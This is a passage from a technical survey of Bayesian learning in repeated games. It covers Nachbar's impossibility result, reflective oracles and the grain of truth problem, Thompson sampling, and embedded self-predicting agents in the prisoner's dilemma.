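Matching pennies shows why. Each player chooses heads or tails, and in each round the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. Suppose the sets are learnable and rich, and let s be any deterministic strategy in the matcher's set. By richness, the evader's set contains a strategy that plays the opposite of s in almost every round. Nachbar calls this the evil twin of s. It is the contrarian from earlier sections, which the matcher must now consider a possible partner.

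If the matcher used s and met the evil twin, it would learn to forecast the twin's moves, because the sets are learnable. It would then foresee losing nearly every round, although tossing a coin would earn 0 on average. So continuing with s could not be a best response at that point. This rules out s even if the actual partner is not the twin, because a best response must remain best after every history the player considers possible, and the matcher considers this one possible.

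Since s could be any deterministic strategy in the set, none of them is a best response. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomised best response can only mix deterministic strategies that are themselves best responses. The 2005 paper shows that the conflict remains even if players randomise and only have to come within a small amount of the best payoff.

Nachbar's simplest example has three strategies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin every round. A player who gives all three positive probability should respond to the partner's first move. For example, the matcher can repeat that move forever and the evader can play the opposite forever, but neither plan is one of the three strategies.

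Suppose both open with heads. The matcher then stays with heads, and the evader switches to tails. The only strategy on the matcher's list that fits the evader's play so far is the fair coin. The matcher therefore believes that nothing it does matters, so it may keep playing heads, which is still a best response to its belief, and lose every round from then on.

The same three strategies can keep players from coordinating even when they want the same thing. In the coordination game, suppose one player opens with Early and the other with Late, and each then plays the other's opening move from then on. Having seen the other switch, each concludes that the other is tossing a coin. Neither sees any reason to change, so they may miss each other every day.

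### All the computable strategies

A larger set would let the players notice such patterns, but a best response would then have to be even more complicated. If each player thinks the other might use any strategy with a k-round memory, a best response has to remember more than k rounds. Elimination learners had the same limit.

The largest set of this kind for programs contains every deterministic computable strategy. It is learnable, because a belief can give each strategy positive probability, and it is rich, because renaming a program's moves gives another program. Nachbar proved that in games where the theorem applies, no computable strategy is a best response to such a belief, or even close to one after every history that the player considers possible.

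This is consistent with the earlier result that, under discounting, a program can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff against a known total partner. The difference is that no program can compute a belief that gives every total player positive probability, because no program can list the total players. For choosing a best response, holding such a belief is equivalent to facing a single partner that randomises in a way no program can compute.

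A player that is a program can hold only beliefs it can compute, such as a belief over all finite automata. It can then compute an approximate best response. But if the set of strategies it considers possible is rich, that response lies outside the set, so a partner with the same belief has ruled it out. Each player in effect believes it is more sophisticated than the other. Nachbar concludes that some naivety of this kind is unavoidable.

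### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

So far each player has known the payoffs in the game. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) assumed that the players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. They found very simple games of this kind in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other's behaviour, even approximately, and almost never come close to equilibrium. This holds whatever the players believe at the start.

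The games are versions of matching pennies in which chance changes each payoff slightly before play begins, and each player sees only its own payoffs. The difficulty is clearest when players care only about the current round and their beliefs about the partner do not depend on their own payoffs. Suppose the matcher wins 1.02 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, and loses 1 otherwise. It is willing to toss a coin only if it forecasts heads with a probability of exactly 2/4.02, or about 0.4975, because with any other forecast one move is strictly better.

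There are only countably many possible histories, so the matcher can make only countably many different forecasts. If its payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that any of these forecasts makes it exactly indifferent is zero. It therefore makes a definite move in every round, and so does the evader. They can't both forecast correctly, because the matcher would then choose the same side as the evader while the evader chose a different side from the matcher. In every round, at least one of them expects the wrong move or is about evenly divided between the two.

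*Belief Learning* points out that much depends on what we ask the players to predict. A player who knows exactly how its partner's moves depend on the partner's payoffs, but doesn't know the payoffs, may find those moves random even though it predicts as well as its information allows. The result also needs a continuous range of payoffs. If the payoffs can take only a few values, players who learn to predict this well also come to know the partner's actual behaviour, and in ordinary matching pennies both would end up tossing fair coins.

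### Players who are only approximately rational

When players optimise exactly, a small change in forecast can change their behaviour abruptly. In ordinary matching pennies, a matcher who forecasts heads with probability 0.49 always plays tails, and one who forecasts heads with probability 0.51 always plays heads. Noguchi (2006), in *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality*, instead studied players whose behaviour changes smoothly with their forecasts and who play every move with at least some small probability. With one common way of smoothing, a matcher who forecasts heads with probability 0.51 might play heads 55 per cent of the time, which lowers its expected payoff by only 0.018 a round.

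Noguchi proved that for any such small margin of error, there are beliefs with which these players come to predict each other and approach an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. The beliefs work for any finite set of moves and payoffs, as long as patience has a fixed upper limit and the smoothing is slight enough. The players do not need to know each other's payoffs. Foster and Young's result therefore depends on exact optimisation.

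Noguchi's result avoids Nachbar's theorem by requiring less of the players' forecasts. Learnability in Nachbar's sense requires a player to forecast well with every combination of strategies from the two players' sets, including combinations that neither player would choose. Noguchi's players only have to forecast well when each uses the strategy it actually chooses. They can still learn a wide range of other strategies. For any beliefs, Noguchi constructs new ones that approximately predict everything the original ones could, as well as the partner's actual strategy.

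The new beliefs rely on random search. A player adopts a hypothesis about which patterns in the record matter, tests it, and tries another if it fails. However, Noguchi constructs all the players' beliefs together, and each player's patterns must be detailed enough to represent the others' patterns. Goyal and Janssen's objection still partly applies, because the players have to share a way of learning even if they share nothing else.

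### Does a player need to foresee an evil twin?

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, also objects to the demand that players be able to predict every combination. In the coordination game, the evil twin of a player who always comes Early always comes Late. The two never meet, so the twin itself earns nothing. If the twin were optimising and had learned to predict its partner, it would come Early. A rational player therefore does not need to prepare for such a twin.

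Norman requires players to learn to predict only the moves that follow when both optimise. This removes the conflict in many coordination games but not in matching pennies, where the evader's best reply to an opponent who always plays heads is to always play tails. In that game the evil twin acts entirely in its own interest, and Norman calls it an "evil genius".

This shows that suitable beliefs exist, not that all beliefs work. The two players who swapped times above optimised throughout but never learned to predict each other. Norman gives two examples of beliefs that work in coordination games. In one, players give equal weight to all strategies with limited memory. In the other, they expect their partner to reciprocate.

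Nachbar accepts that the richness condition is arguably too strong because it ignores payoffs, but notes that it's unclear how much a cautious player should rule out based on payoffs. *Belief Learning* leaves open whether weaker conditions could be met and still restrict players' beliefs in an interesting way.

Players can also reach equilibrium with inconsistent beliefs. A player using fictitious play acts as if the partner draws every move from one fixed but unknown distribution, which is usually false when the partner is learning too. Yet *Belief Learning* reports that an approximately optimising version comes close to equilibrium in every zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in every common interest game. Nachbar's theorem concerns which beliefs can be internally consistent, and does not imply that play must fail to settle.

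### Which games the theorems cover

Nachbar's theorem applies to sufficiently impatient players whenever neither player has a weakly dominant move, one at least as good as any other whatever the partner does. For players of any patience, it requires the stronger condition that the payoff a player can guarantee with a single fixed move is lower than the payoff it could always get if it knew the probabilities of its partner's moves.

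| Game | Guaranteed by a fixed move | Guaranteed if the partner's probabilities are known | Players the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0 | Any patience |
| Coordination game | 0 | 1/2 | Any patience |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 1 | Impatient ones |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | None |

The theorem therefore applies to games of common interest as well as games of conflict, though Norman's reply is strongest where the players' interests agree. Foster and Young's argument is about games of conflict, because it needs a game whose only equilibrium requires both players to randomise.

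Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma when players are impatient, because their best response to any belief is to defect in every round, and any reasonable set of strategies includes that one. Such players can have broad, accurate and consistent beliefs, but they never cooperate.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to all these games, but only if the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Wyeth and colleagues solve it with reflective oracles. These are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and they randomise where a fixed answer would be contradictory.

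## A class of players that contains its own optimal learners

Two programs that try to predict each other by running each other's code never finish, because each run contains a run of the other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced a device that lets them predict each other.

The programs in this section may toss coins and consult the oracle. They can ask it whether a given program's probability of playing Early after a given history is greater than a number p. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

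Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of playing Early is greater than 1/2. It plays Late if the answer is yes and Early if the answer is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program plays Early with probability 1 − r.

- If r were more than 1/2, the program would play Early less than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer no every time, and r would be 0.
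- If r were less than 1/2, the program would play Early more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and r would be 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so r is 1/2. Every reflective oracle answers this question yes with probability 1/2, and the program plays each move with probability 1/2. If the program asks about 2/3 instead, the oracle must answer yes with probability 1/3, and the program plays Early with probability 2/3.

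The oracle's other answers about this program are reliable. It always answers yes when asked whether the original program's probability of playing Early is greater than 0.49, and always answers no for 0.51. By halving the range with each question, a program can find any such probability to within a millionth in 20 questions, but it can't find out whether the probability is exactly 1/2.

The oracle also handles programs that may run forever without choosing a move. Suppose a program plays Early with probability 0.3, plays Late with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must treat it as playing Early with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5, dividing the 0.2 between the two moves. This is called completing the program.

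The oracle completes every program, so a list of all programs is a list of players that always have a move. The list also includes a version of the player D from the diagonal argument. After a history of length n, D does the opposite of what the nth listed player does. If this version is seventh on the list, after a history of length seven it queries the oracle about its own move, gets the result of a fair coin toss, and continues playing.

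### An oracle that programs can only approximate

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, we could write a program that computes the oracle's answer to the question about its own move and then does the opposite. Because this program is deterministic and never consults the oracle, it plays Early with probability 0 or 1. The oracle must then answer with a definite no or yes, but the program's move makes that answer wrong.

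A reflective oracle can be limit-computable, which means that a program can produce an endless series of guesses for each of the oracle's values that converges to the correct one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) compares such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which we can stop whenever we like to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the correct one if the program has run for long enough, but we don't know how long that is.

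For example, whether a given program ever stops is limit-computable. We can guess no, run the program, and change the guess to yes if it stops. The guess is right from some point on, but as long as it is no, we cannot tell whether it will change. Similarly, a learner in Gold's sense eventually settles on a correct guess but may not be able to tell when it has.

Leike and colleagues proved that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists by describing a search for one. The search numbers all possible questions. At stage k, it has a table that gives each of the first k questions a probability of yes, rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in these questions for k steps and checks whether the table is consistent with what they have done so far. If it is, the search adds a question and adjusts the earlier answers slightly. If no such extension passes the check, it goes back and tries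 another table.

A table can pass for a million stages and then fail because a slow program finally outputs a move. But each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The answers therefore converge, though no program can compute in general how accurate they are at a given time, because such a program could be used to compute the oracle.

A reflective oracle also may not be enough to determine whether a program e ever stops. We could query the oracle about a program that runs e and then plays Early. If e stops, the oracle must treat this program as certain to play Early. If e never stops, the oracle can still treat the program that way, so its answers can be identical in both cases. Leike and colleagues proved that no other way of querying the oracle solves this problem for every reflective oracle.

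### Beliefs and best responses within the class

Given one fixed reflective oracle, we can define the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with the oracle's help. This class contains every computable strategy, including those that toss coins, because a program doesn't have to use the oracle.

The class also contains a belief about its own strategies. This belief gives the first strategy on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. A program with the oracle can compute each strategy's probabilities to any precision, so it can update the weights by Bayes' rule and forecast the next move with the weighted average of those probabilities. If the program draws its moves with the probabilities in this forecast, it is playing a strategy from the class.

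Theorists often prefer weights that are larger for strategies with shorter programs. These weights add up to less than 1, and programs can approximate them only from below. Wyeth and colleagues handle this case with a program that queries the oracle about its own completed forecasts. The resulting strategy gives every series of moves at least as much probability as the weighted sum does.

Finally, the class contains a best response to each such belief. With discounted payoffs, a program can estimate the value of each move by looking far enough ahead. But if the two moves are exactly equal in value, a program that compares their values to more and more decimal places will never finish.

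The player can solve this by asking the oracle one question. Scale the payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let v and w be the values of Early and Late. We can write a program that plays Early with probability (v − w + 1)/2. The player asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and plays Early if the answer is yes and Late if it is no. The answer is always yes if Early is better and always no if Late is better. If they are equal, the answer may be random, but then either move is optimal.

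A Bayesian player who believes that its partner's strategy comes from this class therefore has a best response in the same class. Two such players each give some weight to the strategy the other is using, so their beliefs have a grain of truth. Neither has to think it is more sophisticated than the other.

The same method works for players who already know each other's programs. In matching pennies, suppose the matcher asks whether the evader's probability of playing heads is greater than 1/2 and plays heads if so, while the evader asks the same question about the matcher and plays tails if so. If the matcher played heads more than half the time, the evader would always play tails, so the matcher would always play tails too, a contradiction. Assuming the matcher plays heads less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent answers make both play heads with probability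 1/2, which is the equilibrium. Leike and colleagues showed that in any computable game, some strategies in the class are best responses to one another, even after histories that never occur.

### When the players know the game

Wyeth and colleagues applied Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to this class. Suppose players repeat a known game, see each other's moves, and play best responses to beliefs that give some weight to every member of the class. Then, with probability 1, their play eventually becomes almost indistinguishable from that of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, very impatient players come close to tossing a fair coin every round, even though Bayesian players don't have to randomise.

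Each player needs to know its own payoffs but not anyone else's. It also doesn't need to know that the others are Bayesian, because its belief covers all the strategies in the class, sensible or not.

Leike and colleagues had already stated that this kind of convergence follows from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. But according to Wyeth and colleagues, Leike's group did not construct the class of strategies that the theorem needs or prove that the class meets its conditions. Leike's group also wrongly said that all players must know that the others are Bayesian. The later paper supplies both the construction and the proof, and extends reflective oracles from two moves to any finite number. Two of its four authors, Leike and Taylor, also wrote the earlier paper. Wyeth's forum post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem* presents the later paper mostly as a fuller version of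 the earlier one, with definitions and algorithms that had been left implicit.

### When the game is unknown

The earlier paper's main result is about players who don't know what game they are in. Each player sees only its own moves, its own payoffs and whatever else the game shows it, and may not know that there are other players. The game doesn't have to consist of repeated rounds.

A Bayesian player can fail here even if its belief has a grain of truth. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two players unknowingly play matching pennies, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the evader always plays heads. The matcher therefore wins two thirds of the rounds and the evader one third.

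Each player is almost certain that if it departs from its pattern, it will earn nothing from then on. So neither departs, and neither learns that this belief is false. Either player could win every round against its actual partner. If the evader knew the game, it would know that tossing a coin wins half the rounds whatever the matcher does, so it would not accept winning only a third of them.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Then it updates its beliefs and draws again. If the evader assigns 1 per cent probability to the hypothesis that it can safely play tails, it will act on that hypothesis in about one draw in a hundred. A Bayesian player with the same beliefs might never do so, because the expected gain is too small.

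The player has to follow each hypothesis long enough to collect most of the payoff it predicts. It therefore continues until the remaining rounds carry only a small fraction of the total discounted weight, and it lowers this fraction over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fraction falls below 10 per cent after 22 rounds and below 1 per cent after 44.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proved that, for any countable class of environments, this method makes the expected difference between the best payoff still available and what the player will earn go to zero. Each player's environment consists of the game and the other players. This environment is in the oracle's class if all the strategies involved are.

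Leike and colleagues concluded that if every player uses Thompson sampling over the class, the probability that each is playing within epsilon of a best response goes to 1. This holds in every computable game, for any number of players and any epsilon above zero, and the strategies are limit-computable. This convergence is weaker than in a known repeated game, because players may still occasionally depart from equilibrium, as long as this becomes less and less likely. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves convergence to an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for another general learner, again provided that its beliefs have a grain of truth.

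Wyeth and colleagues also corrected the condition on the weights. The earlier paper allowed weights that sum to less than 1, but a player that draws a hypothesis using such weights may end up with none. The later version requires weights that sum to 1 and that a program can compute with the oracle.

### How this fits with the impossibility theorems

Nachbar proved that no sets of strategies can be all of learnable, consistent and rich in games such as matching pennies. The oracle's class is learnable and consistent, so it cannot be rich. It does satisfy the part of the richness condition about renaming moves, because a program can rename the moves of any strategy in the class.

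The class fails the part of the condition that requires a suitable deterministic strategy for every randomising one. Wyeth and colleagues give a counterexample, a strategy that uses the oracle in round n to find which move the nth program on the list is more likely to make, then plays the other one. Any deterministic strategy in the class is the nth on the list for some n, so in round n it makes a move that the counterexample never makes.

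No player in the class needs to worry about its evil twin, because a best response in the class may randomise when two moves are equally good. A partner in the class can find out the probabilities of the player's moves, but not the outcomes of its random choices. Fixing all these outcomes in advance would give a deterministic best response, but typically no program can carry it out, even with the oracle, so it is not in the class.

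Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs drawn from a continuous range, so that players are almost never exactly indifferent between two moves. Wyeth and colleagues instead assume payoffs that a program can compute, and almost no number in a continuous range is computable. The oracle determines how to complete programs that get stuck, and these programs affect the players' forecasts. With computable payoffs, the oracle can therefore make two moves exactly equal in value. For example, a matcher that is indifferent only if it forecasts heads with a probability of exactly 2/4.02 can have that forecast.

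### What a shared oracle settles in advance

All these results assume that the players use the same oracle. This means they share the probabilities of its answers, but each answer is drawn independently. There are many reflective oracles, and they can differ in ways that matter.

In the coordination game, suppose each player asks whether the other is more likely than not to come Early, and comes Early if the answer is yes. There are three consistent sets of answers: both players always come Early, both always come Late, or both toss a coin. Each reflective oracle has one of these sets built in. If the players share an oracle that has both coming Early, they meet on the first day. If one player's oracle has both coming Early and the other's has both coming Late, they never meet, and each player's oracle is wrong about the other player.

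A shared oracle can thus serve as the convention that strangers without agreed roles or labels lack. In this simple case, a Bayesian player would notice that its partner always comes at the other time. But if the partner learns using a different oracle, its strategy may lie outside the player's class, and the player's belief may then have no grain of truth.

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

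Approximating the oracle does not remove the problem. Even if two players agree to use the same search, the one with the faster computer may already have rejected a table that the other still relies on. The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable variant, but it answers correctly only about programs that stop soon enough, so it doesn't cover the full class.

### How long learning may take

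Kalai and Lehrer's theorem sets no date by which play must be close to equilibrium. Some bounds exist for the forecasts alone. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studied a predictor that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses from the oracle's class. If the data follow a computable rule, the expected number of forecasts that are off by more than ε is at most

(K + C) ln 2 / (2ε²),

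where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant that depends on the predictor. If K + C is 1,000, the predictor is off by more than 0.1 in at most about 34,700 rounds on average. The bound doesn't limit when these rounds occur.

Kusum's result also covers rules that apply to only some of the data, such as a rule that every second bit repeats the one before it. The other bits can be anything, including a sequence that no program can compute. In a game, we can write both players' moves as one sequence. A rule for the partner's moves then applies to half of that sequence, and the player's own moves don't have to be computable.

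Good forecasts are not enough when the game is unknown, because the player must also explore. Suppose the evader in the example above assigns a total probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the hypotheses under which it can safely play tails. With Thompson sampling, it would need about 10³⁰ draws on average to select one of them, and each draw lasts many rounds. Weights that halve with each extra bit of program length can easily be this small.

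### Equilibria without cooperation

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect are in equilibrium, so players can converge to equilibrium without ever cooperating.

For example, suppose each player assigns a probability of 99 per cent to the partner always defecting and spreads the other 1 per cent over the whole class. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating in the first round against a partner who always defects reduces a player's average discounted payoff by 0.1. Against any other partner, cooperating can gain the player at most 4, since the payoff is never more than 5 and defecting guarantees at least 1. The expected loss is 0.099 and the expected gain is at most 0.04, so both players defect. Each defection makes them more confident that the partner always defects, so they never cooperate, even though their beliefs have a grain of truth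 and their forecasts are correct.

Thompson sampling would make these players try other hypotheses, but Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two Thompson samplers still might not end up cooperating, because always defecting is also an equilibrium.

Exploration can even destroy existing cooperation. Suppose a player has been cooperating with a GRIM partner, and believes that the partner is GRIM with probability 0.8 and an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.2. As we saw, a Bayesian player with these beliefs and a discount factor of 0.9 cooperates forever. A Thompson sampler has a 20 per cent chance at each draw of treating its partner as an unconditional cooperator. When it does, it defects, and GRIM never cooperates again. The chance that cooperation survives ten draws is about 11 per cent.

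The Thompson sampler still counts as asymptotically optimal because this standard compares its payoff only with the best payoff still available. After the first defection, the best it can do against GRIM is to defect forever. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* also proves a limit on the total payoff a player loses, but only on the assumption that the player can recover from its mistakes.

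## Agents that predict themselves

The Bayesian players in the last two sections learn about their partner from its moves, but they don't treat their own choices as evidence about it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls agents like this "dualistic", because the theory places them outside the world they reason about. Such an agent misses evidence when it plays against a copy of itself, because if it decides to cooperate, the copy does too.

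In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of Bayesian players that also have beliefs about their own future moves. Each of a player's hypotheses describes a "universe" that includes both its own strategy and its partner's. The player updates its beliefs after its own moves as well as its partner's, and makes a separate prediction about its partner for each move it could make. Such players are called embedded, while decoupled players treat their own choice as independent of everything they don't know about their partner.

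For example, suppose a player thinks that it and its partner have the same designer. Either both cooperate 90 per cent of the time or both cooperate 10 per cent of the time, and the two cases are equally likely. A decoupled player expects its partner to cooperate with probability 1/2, so with the usual payoffs it expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. An embedded player reasons that if it cooperates, it is probably in the first case, and its partner will cooperate with probability 0.82. If it defects, that probability falls to 0.18. It expects 2.46 from cooperating and 1.72 from defecting.

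Within each case, the two moves are independent. They are linked only because the player doesn't know which case it is in. If it knew, it would learn nothing more about its partner from its own move, and it would defect.

### One round against a possible copy

Suppose a player gives probability α to its partner running the same program, and so making the same move. Otherwise, it expects its partner to cooperate with probability c, whatever it does itself. With the usual payoffs, it expects

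- 3α + 3c(1 − α) from cooperating, and
- α + (1 + 4c)(1 − α) from defecting.

Cooperating looks better when α is more than (1 + c)/(3 + c).

| Chance that an unrelated partner cooperates (c) | Cooperating looks better if α is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

If the player also expects itself to cooperate with probability c, then α is the correlation coefficient between the two moves, unless c is 0 or 1, when there is no variation. When c is 1/2, the player needs to expect the moves to match with probability above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

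### Similar players who don't know they are similar

Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated version with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Against an unrelated partner, defecting then earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does, so the threshold for α in a single round is always 1/2. Their players care only about the current round, so the threat of later punishment cannot make them cooperate. Decoupled players with the same preferences would always defect.

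The two players are identical, but neither knows this. Each believes that with probability α both use the same strategy, drawn from a list of deterministic strategies, and that otherwise each uses a strategy drawn separately from that list.

Suppose the players have made the same move in every round so far, and let m be the probability that a strategy drawn from the list would have made these moves. If the players are copies, a single draw explains both players' moves, which has probability m. If they are unrelated, it takes two draws, with probability m². The odds that they are copies are therefore α to (1 − α)m, and each player cooperates when

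α > m/(1 + m).

Before the first round m is 1, so the threshold is 1/2. The threshold falls as the players keep matching, even if they only defect. Suppose strategies that always defect against a defector have 1 per cent of the weight on the list. Suppose also that half of the remaining weight belongs to strategies that first cooperate in round 1, a quarter to those that first cooperate in round 2, and so on.

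| Initial probability of a copy (α) | What the two players do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Cooperate from the start |
| 0.1 | Defect for 4 rounds, then always cooperate |
| 0.02 | Defect for 7 rounds, then always cooperate |
| 0.009 | Always defect |

A long run of mutual defection therefore persuades them that they are alike. Once they cooperate, further matches strengthen this belief. In the last row, the players never cooperate because permanent defection is a likely enough explanation of what they see.

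The player risks little by cooperating with an unknown partner. If α is 0.1 and the partner always defects, the player cooperates in the fifth round, sees that its partner is not a copy, and defects from then on. It loses 1 unit of payoff in total.

### Embedded equilibria

Players are in a subjective embedded equilibrium if each one's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict how the game will go. A strategy is a best response if it is best according to the player's predictions conditional on each of its own moves.

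If a player assigns zero probability to its own defection, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what defecting would reveal about its partner. Meulemans and colleagues therefore treat such beliefs as the limit of less certain ones. For example, a player might believe that both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, the player expects its partner to make the same move it does. With the usual payoffs, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Mutual cooperation is therefore a subjective embedded equilibrium even in a single round, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

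The definition also allows bad outcomes that Nash equilibrium rules out. In a single round of the coordination game, suppose one player comes Early and the other Late, and each believes that if it had switched, its partner would have switched too. Neither sees any gain in switching, so they are in a subjective embedded equilibrium. Their belief is true when one player's program is a label-swapped copy of the other's.

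In an embedded equilibrium, the players share one rule for working out what an unexpected move would imply, which a subjective embedded equilibrium does not require. The rule is a probability distribution over the universes that could exist, given how the players are related. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium when the rule holds the other players' strategies fixed. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective ones produce play that no embedded equilibrium does.

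The main convergence theorem extends Kalai and Lehrer's to embedded players in a known repeated game. It assumes that each player's beliefs give positive probability to every possible history and contain a grain of truth, which here means giving some weight to the actual universe, including the player's own strategy. Then, for any ε > 0, with probability above 1 − ε the players eventually play an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, in which their forecasts are off by at most ε. If all players have the same beliefs, their play also comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. If each player's beliefs treat its own strategy as independent of the others', the theorem reduces to convergence to approximate Nash equilibrium.

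None of this guarantees cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma result above requires a large enough α and assumes that the players have identical beliefs, break ties the same way, and ignore the future.

Subjective embedded equilibrium rules out very little when players don't know the game. Meulemans and colleagues proved that any deterministic strategies form such an equilibrium for some beliefs, because each player may be convinced that any other move would be disastrous. Embedded players may be especially prone to this belief, since they can take a departure from their usual behaviour as evidence that they live in a bad universe.

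### How likely is a copy?

So far α has been an arbitrary number. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it should be large if players prefer simple hypotheses. A universal prior gives a universe a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. Two copies of a 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000.

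However, this compares the copy with only one alternative, and α depends on the total weight of the many alternatives. If it takes ten more bits to specify "the partner runs the same program" than "the partner runs some other program", α starts at roughly one in a thousand. "Always defect" is also a very short program, so it could easily have more weight than this. The players would then defect forever, as in the last row of the table. So a preference for simplicity doesn't by itself determine whether they cooperate.

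Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior always links a player's own strategy to its environment, whatever programming language we use to measure program length. The link can be as strong as we like, because for any factor, some strategy and environment have a joint weight more than that many times the product of their separate weights. But the theorem doesn't determine how strong the link is for a given pair of players.

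For such players to have a grain of truth, their hypotheses must include universes that contain players like themselves. Reflective oracles make this possible here too. Meulemans and colleagues also constructed an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which averages the forecasts of all programs of a certain kind. These programs may query an oracle about the inductor's own forecasts, typically about whether it gives the next bit a probability of more than 0.7 of being 1.

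The new oracle handles stuck programs more naturally, because the inductor leaves out their missing probability instead of dividing it arbitrarily among the possible moves. However, all players must use the same prior, and for each bit of output, a program must set a limit on its questions before it asks any. The second restriction rules out planning over an infinite future.

The players can instead plan a few moves ahead and use their self-predictions for the rest. A player that plans one move ahead chooses the move that is best now, assuming that it will later behave as it predicts. As it learns that it always makes this one-step improvement, its predictions come to include it. Planning one step on top of those predictions is then like planning two steps, and so on.

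Meulemans and colleagues proved that this does not always lead to optimal play. For any fixed number of steps that the player looks ahead, there is a universal prior and a computable environment for which it never converges to a best response, even with a grain of truth. Players do converge to an approximate equilibrium if they look further and further ahead and their calculations become increasingly exact, but they still need to share an oracle that no program can compute.

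### Correlation is not influence

Causal decision theory judges a choice by what it causes. Its defenders object that a player's move has no effect on what its copy does in the same round, and that defecting earns more whichever move the copy makes. In their view, cooperating only gives the player evidence that its copy cooperates too.

Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential decision theory, which judges a choice by the outcomes it is evidence for. They reply that a causal calculation suits someone who acts on a system from outside, but a player inside the system predicts less accurately if it ignores what its own choice reveals. Two copies that reason evidentially can also earn 3 each by cooperating, instead of 1 each. A causal theorist could answer that each copy was just lucky to face a cooperative partner and would have earned 5 by defecting.

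The philosopher Arif Ahmed uses a bet to argue against the causal view. *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a forum page about cooperation with distant agents, discusses the case. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Nothing you do can change the past, and Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false. So causal decision theory seems to recommend Bet 1. But if the past determines your choice, everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1.

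One reply on the same page is that a causal theorist may not have to take Bet 1, since you can make P true by taking Bet 2. But this assumes that a choice can make something true about the past. Someone who accepts that could hardly object to a player who relies on its copy to cooperate.

The objection is stronger when the player is wrong about its partner. If α is above 1/2 and the partner always cooperates, both cooperate in every round, and the player becomes more and more certain that it has met a copy of itself. With the usual payoffs, it earns 3 a round forever and never finds out that defecting would earn 5.

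A decoupled player can behave the same way for a different reason. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that doesn't know the structure of the game and assigns probability α to an environment that copies its moves. It comes to cooperate with a similar player if α is above the same threshold. The player falsely believes that its cooperation causes its partner's, but nothing in the game ever contradicts this belief.

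### Haggling with a partner

Players may also be able to cooperate without being similar. Infra-Bayesian haggling, a proposal from 2024, describes learners that start with high demands and lower them when those demands aren't met. The aim is a Pareto-optimal outcome, in which no player can do better without another doing worse.

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for each of the partner's moves. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of these probabilities unspecified. In the simple version here, it specifies only which moves are possible in each situation, and the player prepares for the worst of them. Each player has a finite set of hypotheses and proceeds as follows.

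1. It discards every hypothesis that the record contradicts.
2. Among the rest, it finds those that promise the highest payoff, and picks one at random according to its prior.
3. It plays the best strategy for that hypothesis until the partner does something the hypothesis rules out, then returns to the first step.

One hypothesis allows the partner to do anything. The record can never contradict it, so the player always has something to fall back on.

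A player's demand is the payoff that its current hypothesis predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with the hypothesis that it can defect against a cooperating partner and earn 5 a round. Both defect, so both hypotheses fail. The players then try hypotheses that predict slightly lower payoffs, in which they cooperate some of the time. Since their average payoffs can add up to at most 6, they cannot both get more than 3.

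| How the demands fall | Expected result |
|---|---|
| At about the same speed | 3 each |
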